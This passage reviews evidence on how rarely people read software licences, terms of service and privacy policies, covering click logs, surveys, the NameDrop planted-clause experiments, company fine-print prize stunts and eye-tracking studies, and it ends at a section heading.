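*Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2012) tested whether people read licences more when they are more prominent, and found little effect. The data came from the same panel in January 2007, but the sample now included companies that required buyers to agree to the licence, and covered 47,399 households and 81 companies. Marotta-Wurgler counted the clicks between each licence and the usual path to a purchase. A Spanish translation, *Divulgación como Mecanismo para prevenir la Falla de Mercado* (2017), includes these figures for sessions of at least five pages.

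| Where the licence was | Sessions | Sessions with licence opened | Opening rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link beside a required "I agree" button | 4,513 | 7 | 0.16% |
| One click away | 8,110 | 23 | 0.28% |
| Two clicks away | 9,185 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Three clicks away | 49,079 | 13 | 0.03% |
| Four or more clicks away | 1,395 | 0 | 0% |

Shoppers opened licences one click away about ten times as often as licences three clicks away, but more than 99.7% didn't open even the closer ones. Requiring shoppers to agree to the licence didn't lead more of them to open it than putting the link one click away did.

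In a companion article, *Will Increased Disclosure Help?*, Marotta-Wurgler compared clickwraps with licences that visitors had to find for themselves. Across six ways of counting shoppers and visits, clickwraps raised the opening rate by an average of 0.36 percentage points, or one extra reader for every 278 shoppers. This average is unreliable because the largest of the six differences, 1.32 points, depends on three people out of 205 who started to check out. The other five average only 0.16 points. After adjusting for differences between companies, products and shoppers, Marotta-Wurgler found that clickwraps did slightly worse under the two broader definitions of a shopper.

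Three companies already used the scroll box that the American Law Institute preferred. Buyers didn't have to open the licence to see it, so the only useful measure is time on the page. The median was 65 seconds, and buyers also had to enter personal details on that page, such as their name and address or their card number. That left very little time to read a licence of about 2,300 words.

An informed minority can put pressure on sellers only if the people who read the terms are also willing to refuse to buy when the terms are bad. Marotta-Wurgler scored each licence on 23 terms, according to whether each term treated buyers better or worse than the default rules of US commercial law, and found that readers were equally likely to buy however one-sided the licence was. If that is right, more readers wouldn't necessarily mean more pressure. But the table contains only 44 sessions in which anyone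 opened a licence, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

### Visitors to British public websites

The software data are old and concern contracts, but a second set of logs covers websites with privacy policies. *Does anyone read privacy notices?* (2018) reports figures, mostly for 2017, that the law firm Linklaters obtained from ten British public bodies through freedom-of-information requests. The coverage column below assumes a reading speed of 300 words per minute, as Linklaters did.

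| Public body | Opening rate | Words in policy | Average seconds on page | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Library | 0.007% | 3,420 | 76 | 11% |
| Financial Ombudsman Service | 0.011% | 154 | 36 | 100% |
| NHS England | 0.026% | 797 | 61 | 38% |
| Channel 4 | 0.040% | 3,915 | not available | – |
| University of Manchester | 0.040% | 1,576 | 79 | 25% |
| Natural History Museum | 0.068% | 216 | 43 | 100% |
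| Financial Conduct Authority | 0.105% | 524 | 85 | 81% |
| Information Commissioner | 0.454% | 4,598 | 162 | 18% |
| British Council | 0.962% | 251 | 192 | 100% |
| Bank of England | not available | 1,291 | 71 | 27% |

About one in 2,500 visitors to Channel 4's site opened the policy, and fewer than one in 14,000 did at the British Library's. These rates are not directly comparable with those for software shoppers, because someone looking up a library's opening hours isn't buying anything or signing a contract. The Information Commissioner's rate of nearly one in 200 is also a special case, because the commissioner enforces data protection law and the site attracts people interested in privacy. Some were presumably professionals who wanted to see how the regulator had worded its own policy.

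The British Library's policy is more than four times as long as NHS England's, but visitors spent an average of only 15 seconds longer on it. Most of the average times are between about 30 and 90 seconds, and only the British Council's exceeds three minutes. People seem to spend a minute or so on a policy whatever its length, so the share they cover falls as policies grow. Linklaters expected policies written for the GDPR to run to 4,000 or 5,000 words. If visitors spent 90 seconds on one of these, the average for the existing policies, they would cover around 10% of it.

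The British Council's policy has 251 words, which take 50 seconds to read at 300 words per minute. Visitors spent an average of 192 seconds on the page. The text was at about college level, but even at the 182 words per minute that Brysbaert reports for passages with long words, it would take only 83 seconds to read. Some visitors may have read it twice, but a few who left the page open would be enough to raise the average. Such visits could also have raised the average for the British Library's policy, so the typical visitor there may well have stayed for less than 76 seconds.

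### What people say they read

Surveys give much higher reading rates than website logs. *Strategies for reducing online privacy risks* (Culnan and Milne, 2004) found that about 45% of respondents never or rarely read online privacy policies, which suggests that more than half read them at least sometimes. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 9% of American adults said they always read a privacy policy before agreeing to it, 13% said often, 38% sometimes and 36% never.

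In 2023, Pew asked Americans how often they agree to privacy policies without reading them. According to MediaPost's *Many Americans Still Don't Know What Companies Do With Their Data*, 56% said they frequently do, and 69% saw the policies as just something to get past. Another 18% said they rarely or never agree without reading. A commercial survey of 1,000 American adults, covered in PetaPixel's *40% of Americans Never Read The Data Privacy Policies They Sign* (2026), found that 92% were worried about the collection of their data.

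Part of the gap between surveys and logs is only apparent, because surveys count people and logs count occasions. Someone who has to agree to a policy every week and reads one a year can honestly answer "sometimes" while opening only 2% of them. "Reading" can also mean anything from studying the text to glancing at the headings. Bakos and colleagues describe two surveys of students that show how much the wording matters. In one, 4% of those who shopped online said they read standard contracts "as a general matter". In the other, 60% said they skim or read parts of a contract before agreeing.

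These differences can't explain the people who say they always read. If 9% of people really did, at least 9% of those who click "I agree" next to a link would open the document. In Marotta-Wurgler's data, the highest rate under any definition was 1.5%, for software buyers who had to agree to the licence. The comparison is imperfect because the 9% is for privacy policies in 2019 and the 1.5% is for software licences in 2007, but that is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference. More likely, many people exaggerate, or remember the one policy they read and forget the rest.

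Survey questions may encourage people to overstate how often they read privacy notices. Culnan and Milne (2001), in *The Culnan-Milne Survey on Consumers & Online Privacy Notices*, first told respondents that these notices explain how a company uses their information and what choices they have, and then asked how often they read them. That introduction makes "never" a slightly embarrassing answer. Self-reported reading times, like those Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch collected from older adults, probably have the same problem.

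### Clicking out of habit

Logs from screens that people can't avoid help explain why they don't read. *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. A smaller share of users consented when the request was polite or when the wording of the buttons made it clear that the decision was voluntary. This was surprising because social psychologists had found that politeness makes people more likely to agree.

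Böhme and Köpsell attribute this to habit. So many licence agreements have blocked people until they clicked "accept" that they now accept anything that looks like one. A polite request looks less familiar, so more people stop and decide. The users had chosen a privacy tool and presumably cared about privacy more than most, but more than half spent less than eight seconds on the dialog, according to a passage Sauro quotes in *Do Users Read License Agreements?*. At 250 words per minute, a person can read 33 words in eight seconds.

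Sauro found a similar pattern in the logs of about 2,500 people installing consumer software, who spent a median of six seconds on the licence screen. Assuming reading the full licence takes at least two minutes, Sauro estimated that no more than 8% of users could have read it all. The true share is probably lower, since the 8% would include anyone who stepped away during the installation.

Sauro also offers a simpler explanation than habit. People have often already paid for the software when they see the licence, they can't negotiate, and the program won't install if they refuse. Reading the licence is therefore a waste of time, and six seconds is a sensible time to look at it. Böhme and Köpsell's results on button wording also fit this explanation, because people who see a button that presents the decision as voluntary learn that they can refuse. The effect of politeness is harder to explain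 this way, because "please" adds no information about people's options, so it is better evidence for habit.

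## The NameDrop experiments: agreeing to give up a child or a kidney

Website logs record how long a document stayed on someone's screen, but not whether the person noticed what was in it. To test this, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invented a social network called NameDrop and put absurd clauses in its terms of service. They first tested 543 American undergraduates, whose terms required them to give up their first-born child. In 2017 they tested 500 adults aged 50 and over, whose terms required them to give up a kidney. Most people in both groups accepted the terms, and very few mentioned the clause afterwards.

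### The fake sign-up

The students came from a large communication class at a university in the eastern United States. The researchers told them that their university was working with NameDrop and that they had to sign up to help evaluate the site before its launch. NameDrop's privacy policy and terms of service were modified versions of LinkedIn's. According to Sophos News' *Users sign away their firstborns on fake social network* (2016), the privacy policy had 7,977 words and the terms had 4,316.

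Students could agree to the privacy policy through a "quick join" clickwrap without opening it. The terms had no such shortcut, so every student saw the full text. The terms contained both planted clauses. One allowed NameDrop to share users' data with third parties, including the US National Security Agency (NSA), and warned that this could affect users' chances of getting a job, a bank loan or a university place. The other made all users "immediately assign their first-born child" to the company. Users without children would remain bound until 2050.

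For the second study, published in 2022, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch recruited and paid participants through the survey company Qualtrics. They put older faces on NameDrop's front page and, after feedback that the child clause didn't suit older people, asked for a kidney instead. The new clause required users to have the operation within six months and pay for it themselves. Anyone without a spare kidney would owe a substitute: "hand, arm, foot, leg, eyeball, ear, etc." This time the data-sharing clause was in the privacy policy, along with a new clause that let NameDrop switch on a user's camera and microphone without notice.

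The front page in the second study was only a picture. Below it, participants could either sign up and agree to the privacy policy or read the policy first. This made the policy much harder to overlook than the small link on most real sites. That is probably one reason about a quarter of participants opened it, compared with one or two in 1,000 of the software shoppers that Bakos and colleagues tracked. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite an earlier experiment by Groom and Calo with a fake search engine, in which none of 120 participants clicked the policy link.

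### How much people had time to read

The two groups behaved similarly, although the older adults stayed longer and refused more often.

| | Students | Adults aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 543 | 500 |
| Skipped the privacy policy | 399 (74%) | 388 (77.6%) |
| Time on policy, if opened: mean | 73 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Time on policy, if opened: median | 14 seconds | 24 seconds |
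| Accepted the policy | 97% | 91.4% |
| Words in the terms | 4,316 | 4,741 |
| Time on terms: mean | 51 seconds | 81 seconds |
| Time on terms: median | 14 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Coverage of the terms at the median time | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Accepted the terms | 93% | 83.4% |
| Mentioned the child or kidney clause | 9 (1.7%) | 4 (0.8%) |

The coverage figures assume a reading speed of 250 words per minute. At that speed, the median older adult, who had the terms open for 31.6 seconds, could read about 132 words. At the speeds Brysbaert gives for most adults, they could read 92 to 158 words, and probably fewer if they were over 60. The kidney clause is about 130 words long, so the typical participant had time to read only that clause. They also had to scroll past the whole document to reach the "agree" and "do not agree" buttons at the bottom, which must have taken some of that time.

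Thirty-seven of the 500 older adults had the terms open for at least five minutes, and the longest stay was almost 21 minutes, long enough to read them in full at 250 words per minute. These long stays raised the mean to 81 seconds, far above the median, but someone reading at that speed would still get through only about 7% of the terms in 81 seconds.

Students who opened the privacy policy spent a mean of 73 seconds on it, according to the 2016 draft and the abstract of the published paper. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's later article on older adults gives 76 seconds. The 73-second figure is more likely to be right because it appears in both versions of the original paper, but the difference matters little. Either figure is enough time to read about 4% of the policy, and the median of 14 seconds better represents a typical student.

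Some news articles got the reading times wrong. PCWorld's *Goodbye firstborn children* gives 73 seconds as the longest anyone spent on the policy, but that was the average. Consumerist's *Study* (2016) applies the 51-second average for the terms to only the 144 students who opened the policy. It describes the other 399 as having skipped all the fine print, but all 543 had the terms in front of them.

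### Whether people who didn't mention the clause had missed it

The best-known figure from the first study is that 98% of students missed the planted clauses, meaning that they didn't mention them when the researchers asked an open question after the sign-up about any concerns with the documents. Nine students mentioned the child clause and 11 raised concerns about data sharing, only one of whom named the NSA, according to UConn Today's *The Privacy Paradox* (2016). Among the older adults, four mentioned the kidney clause, one mentioned the camera and microphone, and nobody mentioned the NSA.

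Someone who took the kidney clause for a joke had no reason to report it as a concern, and someone who guessed it was a test might have kept quiet or just wanted to finish the survey. A direct question, such as whether the terms had mentioned organs, would have identified some of these people, but it would also have led others to say yes when they hadn't seen the clause.

The second study may have undercounted the people who noticed the clause. Eighty-three people rejected the terms, but only four people in the whole sample named the clause, so at least 79 refused without naming it. If all 83 had seen it, the share of people who noticed it would be nearly 17% instead of 0.8%.

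However, people who rejected the terms spent about as long on them as those who accepted (p = 0.78). If they had found the clause by reading carefully, they should have taken longer. This isn't conclusive, because someone who happens to see the word "kidneys" while scrolling may stop there and refuse.

Of the 112 older adults who opened the privacy policy, 43 (38%) rejected it, yet almost nobody mentioned its planted clauses. Many who rejected it were probably wary of the site in general, or didn't want to agree to something they hadn't read. Refusing was also easy, since the survey continued whichever button they chose.

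Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch gave all 500 people the same terms, so they had no control group. If they had removed the kidney clause for half the participants, the difference in refusals between the two halves would have shown how many people refused because of the clause.

In the average reading time of 81 seconds, a person could read about 340 words. If everyone had read one unbroken passage of that length, starting at a random place, about 10% would have seen some part of the kidney clause. People usually start at the top, and the clause was in section 3.3, so the real share may well be lower. But its heading contained the words "organ-assignment clause", which a person skimming the headings could have noticed. The true share who noticed the clause was probably above 0.8%, but it seems very unlikely to have been anywhere near half.

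The students who declined the terms spent 90 seconds longer on them than those who accepted. The overall mean was 51 seconds and 7% declined, so decliners spent about 135 seconds on average and the rest about 45. Decliners could therefore have read about 13% of the terms, enough for some of them to have found a clause. About 38 students declined, four times as many as mentioned the child clause, so the 98% may be slightly too high as well.

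It is unclear whether the nine students who mentioned the child clause agreed to the terms. Sovern wrote in *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*, a response to the 2016 draft, that all the students signed up, including those nine. But according to the published abstract, 7% declined the terms, so signing up can't have meant agreeing to them. The draft may have counted everyone who reached the end of the sign-up, if refusing didn't stop them. The published figures don't show that people read the clause and knowingly accepted it.

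### Trust, low stakes and unusual participants

The students had good reason to be less careful than usual, because their own university seemed to vouch for NameDrop. The older adults had no such connection, but they knew they were taking part in academic research and had agreed to a university-approved consent form. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch acknowledge that this may have made people more willing to accept the documents without scrutiny, but argue that trust also plays a part in real sign-ups, for example when a friend already uses a service or a university requires its students to use certain software.

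That is true, but people have more reason to trust an experiment. A participant can be fairly sure that university researchers won't take anyone's kidney, regardless of the terms. A friend's recommendation doesn't protect users in the same way from a company that sells data.

Participants also had little to lose. NameDrop told the older adults that they could delete their accounts after the review, and Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch concede that a professional networking site may not have mattered much to people of that age. Paid survey-takers have an incentive to hurry. The whole survey, including a second part on reading habits, took an average of 23 minutes, while reading both documents in full would have taken about 50 minutes.

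Trust and low stakes could both explain why people accepted the terms, but they explain less convincingly why people didn't read them. The software shoppers in the website logs were considering spending their own money with sellers no university had vouched for, and they opened the documents far less often. Asking people to evaluate a site and offering them the policy as one of two options should, if anything, encourage reading. The finding that people read so little is therefore believable, but the acceptance rates are weak evidence of what people would agree to when they have something to lose. The second study doesn't change this, because it used the same kind of artificial sign-up.

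The second study largely answers the objection that students are unusual. Its participants were between 50 and 86 years old, with an average age of 59, and they skipped the privacy policy slightly more often than the students had. Age may make some difference, because their median time with the terms open was more than twice the students' and they were more than twice as likely to reject them. The sample wasn't representative of older Americans, since 74% were women and most were at the younger end of the age range. But a more balanced sample probably wouldn't have raised coverage from 3% to anything close to full reading.

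The two groups also gave similar reasons for not reading. One student said that not reading had become "a cultural norm", and another saw no point in pages about privacy when the site was "there to do something much more interesting". Older adults wrote that they were in a hurry, that the documents were tedious or confusing, and that ignoring them was a habit. Only 39 of the 500 mentioned the documents' length as a concern and 16 mentioned their complexity, though the question didn't ask about either.

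In the first study, students who felt more overloaded with information were less likely to read terms when signing up, or new versions when terms and policies changed. This is a correlation, and the causation could run either way, since people who don't want to read may use "there's too much of it" as an excuse.

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, a submission to Canada's privacy regulator that shares the study's title, Obar (2016) argues that length and complexity are only part of the problem. Most people see the documents as an obstacle to what they came to do, so they may not pay much more attention to shorter ones. Obar points out that millions of Canadians deal with their tax paperwork every year, but taxes are compulsory and people can get help with them. Managing privacy is optional, and there is little comparable support for it.

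### Whether it matters that the clause is unenforceable

No court would make anyone hand over a child or a kidney. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch accept that a company could probably never legally demand an organ. According to KQED's *Companies Are Sneaking Soul Sales and Zombies Into User Agreements for Fun*, a firm that put a first-born clause in the terms of a London Wi-Fi hotspot said much the same about its own clause. A person who reads such a clause and clicks "agree" anyway may have correctly concluded that it can't be enforced.

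This is a valid criticism of the acceptance rates for both the child and the kidney clauses. But it can't explain why so few participants noticed them, because people have to see a clause before they can dismiss it as void.

The objection can also serve as a defence of not reading. *More on Terms of Service* (2016), a blog post about the first NameDrop study, argues that consumers are probably rational to ignore such terms. If courts throw out the outrageous clauses and the rest are much as people expect, people gain very little by reading. But many unpleasant terms are enforceable, and someone who doesn't read will miss the few Facebook terms that Ayres and Schwartz found to be worse than users expected.

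Even an unenforceable clause can harm people who believe it is binding. Furth-Matzkin (2021), in *Consumer Contracts in Action*, summarises research on rental contracts, which often include illegal terms, such as making tenants pay for repairs that are the landlord's responsibility. In a survey of 200 tenants, most said the lease was their main source of information about their rights. In randomised experiments, tenants who had read a lease with an unenforceable disclaimer were more likely to bear costs that the law puts on landlords. They were also less likely to look up their rights online, and the disclaimer misled even some of those who did.

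People can be surprisingly deferential to contracts they never read. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) reports four experiments in which a seller lies about a product and the buyer signs an unread contract that contradicts the lie. The marketing company Vertrue did this for two decades, selling memberships over the phone with a "free trial" while its fine print allowed it to keep charging customers who didn't cancel in time. It had to pay nearly $30 million in restitution to more than 500,000 people.

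Participants without legal training, unlike those with it, tended to think the buyer had consented to such a contract and that a court would enforce it. Whether the seller had lied made little difference to their view. The fine print also made people less inclined to sue, complain to the company or even post a bad review. Telling them about consumer protection laws weakened these beliefs but didn't get rid of them.

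This is a good reply to the claim that unenforceable clauses are harmless, but it doesn't apply to NameDrop's. A tenant can easily believe that a lease makes them liable for a broken boiler, whereas nobody would have a kidney removed because a networking site's terms required it. These experiments also asked people to judge scenarios, and a person who has actually lost money may be more likely to contest the clause.

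Companies don't always insist on their terms. Furth-Matzkin sent testers to return goods to shops whose written policies didn't oblige them to accept the returns. Many shops took the goods back, some at once and others after a complaint. That makes ignoring the terms look more sensible, at least for people who are willing to ask, since someone who reads the policy and believes it may never try to return the goods.

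Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch argue that if 417 of 500 people will agree to give up a kidney or an eyeball, they could agree to many harmful but legal terms. The conclusion is reasonable, but it follows from how little people read, and the 417 acceptances add almost no further support. A plausible but costly clause, such as a large cancellation fee, would have been a better test of what people accept.

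### What the older adults said about their reading

The second study was part of a longer survey that also asked participants how long they spent reading the documents of real services when they signed up. They reported an average of more than 16 minutes each for the privacy policies of Facebook and Instagram, and about 15 minutes each for those of Twitter and YouTube. Their estimates for the terms of service were around 12 to 13 minutes.

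The same group spent an average of 81 seconds on NameDrop's terms. Even the lower estimate of 12 minutes is about nine times that average and 23 times the median. For the privacy policy, 16 minutes is almost 14 times the measured mean, which excludes the 388 people who never opened it.

The comparison is imperfect because participants were recalling sign-ups that may have happened years earlier, and they may have taken more care with a network they wanted to join. A few very high answers could also have raised the averages. But only 37 of the 500 spent at least five minutes on NameDrop's terms, so participants would have had to behave very differently at other sign-ups to explain the gap. Most of the gap is probably due to exaggeration or poor memory.

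Participants' answers about skipping the terms were no more reliable. At the end of the survey, the researchers showed them the sign-up page again and asked whether they often clicked "join" on such pages without reading the terms. Some replies were emphatic, such as "Never join anything without reading". The researchers counted 185 people whose answers indicated that they skipped the terms neither often nor sometimes. Only 112 people had opened NameDrop's privacy policy earlier in the survey, so at least 73 of the 185 had agreed to it without opening it.

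## Hidden prizes and absurd clauses in real products

NameDrop's users knew they were taking part in research and had little at stake. Several companies have planted clauses in the terms of real products, where customers were spending money or going online and didn't know anyone was testing them. The five best-known cases date from 2005 to 2019. Four produced a usable count, and in each of those at most one person responded to the clause. All five brought the companies publicity, and news reports got several of the numbers wrong.

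### Prizes for anyone who read that far

A section of a licence agreement from PC Pitstop, an American software company, promised a "special consideration which may include financial compensation" to a limited number of people who read it and got in touch (quoted in Ayres and Schwartz). In a February 2005 column, reprinted in PC Pitstop's *4 Years Later*, the technology journalist Larry Magid reported that one person had written in after four months and more than 3,000 downloads, a rate of about 0.03%. The company sent that person $1,000.

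The company later reported five months and 3,000 sales instead. Magid's figures are probably more reliable because they date from the time, but some people who download a program never install it, so fewer than 3,000 may have been shown the licence.

The offer was also vague. It named no sum and read like the rest of the licence. It is quite possible that some of the 3,000 read the clause but didn't believe it offered real money, as one commenter suggested under *Man Finds $1,000 Prize in EULA* (bhtooefr, 2005), a post on the technology site Slashdot.

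The company, now called PC Matic, repeated the test in 2015. According to PC Matic's *Jackpot from the Fine Print*, a customer named Stephen Ellerin wrote in and received $500 after a month and a half and about 60,000 downloads. This rate, 0.002%, is about a twentieth of the earlier one, but only one person claimed the prize each time, so the difference could be luck.

Squaremouth, a Florida company that sells travel insurance, launched a contest on 11 February 2019 with $10,000 for the first person to find the offer in its policy documents. It expected the contest to run for up to a year, but Donelan Andrews, a teacher from Georgia, claimed the prize after 23 hours. The offer was on the last page of a document of nearly 4,000 words, according to Business Insurance's *Teacher with soul of a risk manager hits insurance jackpot*. Reading the whole document would take about 16 minutes at 250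 words per minute.

FOX 35 Orlando's *Georgia teacher wins $10,000 in St. Pete company's 'fine print' contest* reports that Squaremouth had sent the policy to 73 buyers. One in 73 is 1.4%, more than 40 times PC Pitstop's rate. But the contest closed with the first claim, at most a day after the buyers received the policy, and others might have read it before their trip. More than 73 people may also have had a chance to win, because Squaremouth's rules let people enter by requesting a free sample policy.

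If insurance buyers were no more attentive than PC Pitstop's customers, the chance that any of 73 buyers would find the prize would be about 2.4%. So they probably do read more, which makes sense because most are over 45 and want cover for expensive trips, as a company spokeswoman told Manning in *St. Pete travel insurance highlights its values through contests*. They also received the document after buying the policy, so they didn't have to get through it to buy.

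### Souls, first-born children and community service

On 1 April 2010, the British video game retailer Gamestation changed its online terms so that anyone who ordered that day gave the company an option to claim, "for now and for ever more, your immortal soul". Clicking a link in the clause cancelled the option and led to a £5 voucher. According to Out-Law News' *Nobody reads terms and conditions* (2010), a company spokesman said that 7,500 people made purchases that day and none of them clicked the link.

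Many retellings give a different result, that 88% of customers missed the clause and 12% opted out. Martin's *GameStation* (2010), on the technology site bit-tech, gave this version, and Consumerist's *Read Fine Print Or GameStation May Own Your Soul* (2010) repeated it. But the 88% came from research that Gamestation had done before the test. The company's press release, reproduced in Skinner's *Your soul is mine* (2010), gives that figure as the reason for the test, and Out-Law News also traces the 12% to earlier research. Silicon UK's *Games Reseller Buys 7500 Immortal Souls* reported that the 7,500 customers were 88% of all buyers over two weeks. That would mean about 1,000 others opted out, which contradicts the spokesman.

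The figure of 7,500 is also open to some doubt. MCV's *Gamestations April Fools stunt* quotes a Gamestation manager who expected "hundreds" of souls from an average day's trading, and it attributes the 7,500 to another website. The figure is still the best available because Out-Law News got it from the company.

In the text that Consumerist quotes, the opt-out is a link inside the clause, so customers had to open the terms to click it. Several reports, and the press release itself, describe a box to tick. If that box was at the checkout, people who tick everything out of habit would count as having noticed the clause. With the link, the test is more likely to have missed people who noticed the clause than to have counted people who didn't. The clause didn't mention the voucher, so a customer who read it and laughed had no particular reason to click.

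F-Secure's *Tainted Love* (2014) describes how contractors for the Finnish security company set up a free Wi-Fi hotspot in a café in London's Canary Wharf financial district. Users had to accept a page of terms, and one clause, shown in F-Secure's *Terms of Service* (2014), required them to give up their "first born child" on demand, or their "most beloved pet" if they had no children. Six people accepted in about an hour and a half, and the team then took the page down.

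The detection rate is unknown because F-Secure didn't say how many people saw the page and turned back, or whether any of the six had read the clause. A graphic in its report headed "What happened in 30 minutes?" lists the six acceptances beside 250 devices detected and 33 connected. Six out of 33 is not an acceptance rate, because the larger numbers come from a second site near Parliament, and DW's *How safe is public WiFi?* (2014) confirms that users there saw no terms.

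For two weeks in the summer of 2017, Purple, a Manchester company that runs Wi-Fi hotspots for other businesses, included a clause in its terms that let it demand 1,000 hours of community service, such as cleaning portable lavatories or painting snail shells. Purple's *Be careful when accepting terms for free WiFi* (2017) reports that one of 22,275 users in 32 countries spotted the clause. The company says that everyone could have won a prize by flagging it, but the published clause doesn't mention a prize, and it is unclear how users would have known about one.

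One in 22,275 is 0.0045%. *22,000 people agreed to community service for free WiFi* (Ellor, 2017), on Purple's own site, gave it as 0.000045%, and *Tens of thousands unwittingly sign up to clean toilets and unblock sewers* (Sulleyman, 2017), in The Independent, repeated that figure. Someone evidently divided 1 by 22,275 and added a percent sign without multiplying by 100. The published figure would mean one person in 2.2 million.

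### What the rates measure

The last column of the table shows how high the rate could plausibly be, given how few people responded. It is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, which accounts only for random variation.

| Case | People exposed | People who responded | Rate | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC Pitstop, 2005 | about 3,000 | 1 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| Gamestation, 2010 | 7,500 | 0 | 0% | 0.05% |
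| London Wi-Fi, 2014 | unknown | unknown | – | – |
| PC Matic, 2015 | about 60,000 | 1 | 0.002% | 0.006% |
| Purple, 2017 | 22,275 | 1 | 0.0045% | 0.025% |
| Squaremouth, 2019 | 73 | 1 | 1.4% | 5% |

Apart from Squaremouth's, these rates are far below the 0.8% and 1.7% in the NameDrop experiments, partly because Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked every participant for concerns, while the companies waited for people to contact them. The true detection rates are therefore higher than those in the table, by an unknown amount. But even if only one in 100 of the people who noticed Purple's clause reported it, fewer than one user in 200 noticed it.

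The prizes partly address this problem because they gave readers a reason to speak up. They also avoid the objection that a planted clause is unenforceable, since readers who found the offer had something to gain by taking it seriously. But a hidden prize can't encourage anyone to read, because people learn of it only by reading, so these contests measured how many people read the fine print anyway. To find out whether money makes people read, a company would have to announce the prize in advance, and none of these companies did.

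It is hard to know how far to trust these numbers, because every count comes from the company that ran the stunt, and the companies wanted attention. F-Secure sells a tool for protecting people on public Wi-Fi. Purple announced its result alongside its GDPR compliance. Squaremouth's spokeswoman said that the contests "give us visibility as a company and we love that". A Slashdot commenter called PC Pitstop's $1,000 prize brilliant marketing, given the coverage it bought. A company that found its customers moderately careful might not have issued a press release, so the published cases probably lean towards the extreme.

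There were no control groups either, so a low response rate could mean that people never looked at the licence or that they gave up before they reached the clause. PC Pitstop could have distinguished the two by putting its offer in the first paragraph for half its customers.

The stunts still support the better studies. They involved real products, which helps answer the objection that people might have read more of NameDrop's terms if the service had been real. PC Pitstop's 0.03% is also not far from the 0.05% to 0.17% of software shoppers who opened a licence in Bakos and colleagues' data, although the two figures measure different things. If people generally did read their contracts, several unconnected companies would all have to be exaggerating greatly.

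### What one reader can do

The prize cases show that a single reader can be enough to bring a clause to light. The time this takes depends on the detection rate and on how many people see the document:

average wait for the first finder = 1 ÷ (detection rate × new readers per day)

People find a hidden clause sooner in a popular product. PC Pitstop, with about 25 downloads a day, waited four months for someone to find its clause. PC Matic, with more than 1,300 a day in 2015, waited six weeks, even though a smaller share of its users found the clause. But popularity doesn't reduce the number of people who agree before someone finds it. That number averages roughly 1 divided by the detection rate, which is the share of all people who receive the document, whether or not they read it, who report the clause. At Purple's rate, about 22,000 people would accept a clause before anyone reported it.

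In February 2024 Tax Policy Associates, a British think tank, promised in its privacy policy to send a bottle of good wine to the first person who got in touch. Nobody did until May, according to the BBC's *Free wine hidden in small print claimed after three months*, and an earlier attempt had taken four months. The think tank published no visitor numbers, so the share of visitors who noticed the offer is unknown. Its head, Dan Neidle, said that the finder had "kind of cheated", because they were looking for examples to help write their own privacy policy.

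The other finders weren't typical customers either. Ellerin said he always reads licence agreements. Andrews teaches consumer economics, and Squaremouth's *How a Former Test Question Sparked $30,000 in Rewards for This Teacher* (2019) describes her as reading every contract when she buys something. Most large companies have some customers like this, so a harmful clause in a popular product is unlikely to stay unread for ever.

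Someone who finds a hidden clause has to warn other customers to help them, because a lost sale or two can't protect them in the way the informed-minority hypothesis supposes. In the prize cases, the finders wrote only to the organisations, which then publicised the story themselves because they wanted it known. A company that had hidden a large cancellation fee wouldn't want the publicity, and it wouldn't pay anyone $10,000 for pointing the fee out. A customer who finds a fee like that can shop elsewhere without telling the people who go on agreeing to it.

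## What eye tracking shows about skimming

Eye tracking records where people look on the whole page and for how long, while a planted clause shows only whether they noticed one passage. Steinfeld (2016), in *I agree to the terms and conditions*, ran the best-known eye-tracking experiment on privacy policies. Most people skipped the policy when it was behind a link, but Steinfeld says those who were shown the text directly read it "quite carefully". The website logs support the first finding, but the second is harder to accept because those people spent only about a minute on the text.

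### How a tracker records reading

The eye has to keep moving to read a line of text because the fovea, the part of the retina responsible for sharp vision, takes in only about 2% of the visual area, according to *Information acquisition and cognitive processes during strategic decision-making*. The eye's pauses are called fixations, and the jumps between them are called saccades. In *Feedback beyond accuracy*, saccades averaged 29 milliseconds among people reading articles, compared with 200 to 250 milliseconds for a typical fixation.

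Most eye trackers film light reflected from the eye's surface and the retina, and calculate the direction of gaze from the positions of the reflections, as *Mobile Reading Attention of College Students in Different Reading Environments* explains. At the start of a session, the participant looks at a few points on the screen so that the software can match eye positions to places on the page. A tracker that takes 120 measurements a second records 24 to 30 during a typical fixation and three or four during a saccade. The software groups consecutive measurements that stay close together into a single fixation.

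*Beyond the Fine Print* (Turner, 2025), an undergraduate study of icons in privacy policies, reports an average of 3,925 fixations in 52 seconds of viewing, or about 75 a second. People make about four fixations a second. The tracker took 150 measurements a second, so the figure probably counts measurements of some kind rather than fixations.

Researchers also divide the page into areas of interest, such as a heading, a paragraph or the "accept" button. Dwell time is how long a person looks at an area, and an area with no fixations counts as skipped. The order in which someone looks at the areas shows whether they went from top to bottom or jumped around. In *EyeTC*, Toreini, Langner and colleagues (2021) built software that highlights the passages a user's eyes have missed.

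People's eyes move differently when they skim than when they read. In *Reading and skimming clinical information*, medical students read short patient descriptions, either to understand them or just to get the gist.

| Average | Reading to understand | Skimming for the gist |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 21.9 seconds | 9.2 seconds |
| Words per minute | 202 | 471 |
| Number of fixations | 83 | 38 |
| Length of a fixation | 214 milliseconds | 193 milliseconds |

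The times and speeds imply that a description was about 73 words long. The students made slightly more than one fixation per word when they read and about one for every two words when they skimmed. Each fixation was only a tenth shorter when they skimmed, so nearly all of the time they saved came from skipping words. They also jumped back less often to text they had already passed.

Skimmers process the words they look at. *The impact of skim reading and navigation when reading hyperlinks* describes an early experiment by Just and Carpenter in which skimmers read about two and a half times as fast as normal readers but still looked longer at rare words and long words. In *One page of text*, people who read a page thoroughly returned to each word more often than usual and understood more.

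### Steinfeld's two groups

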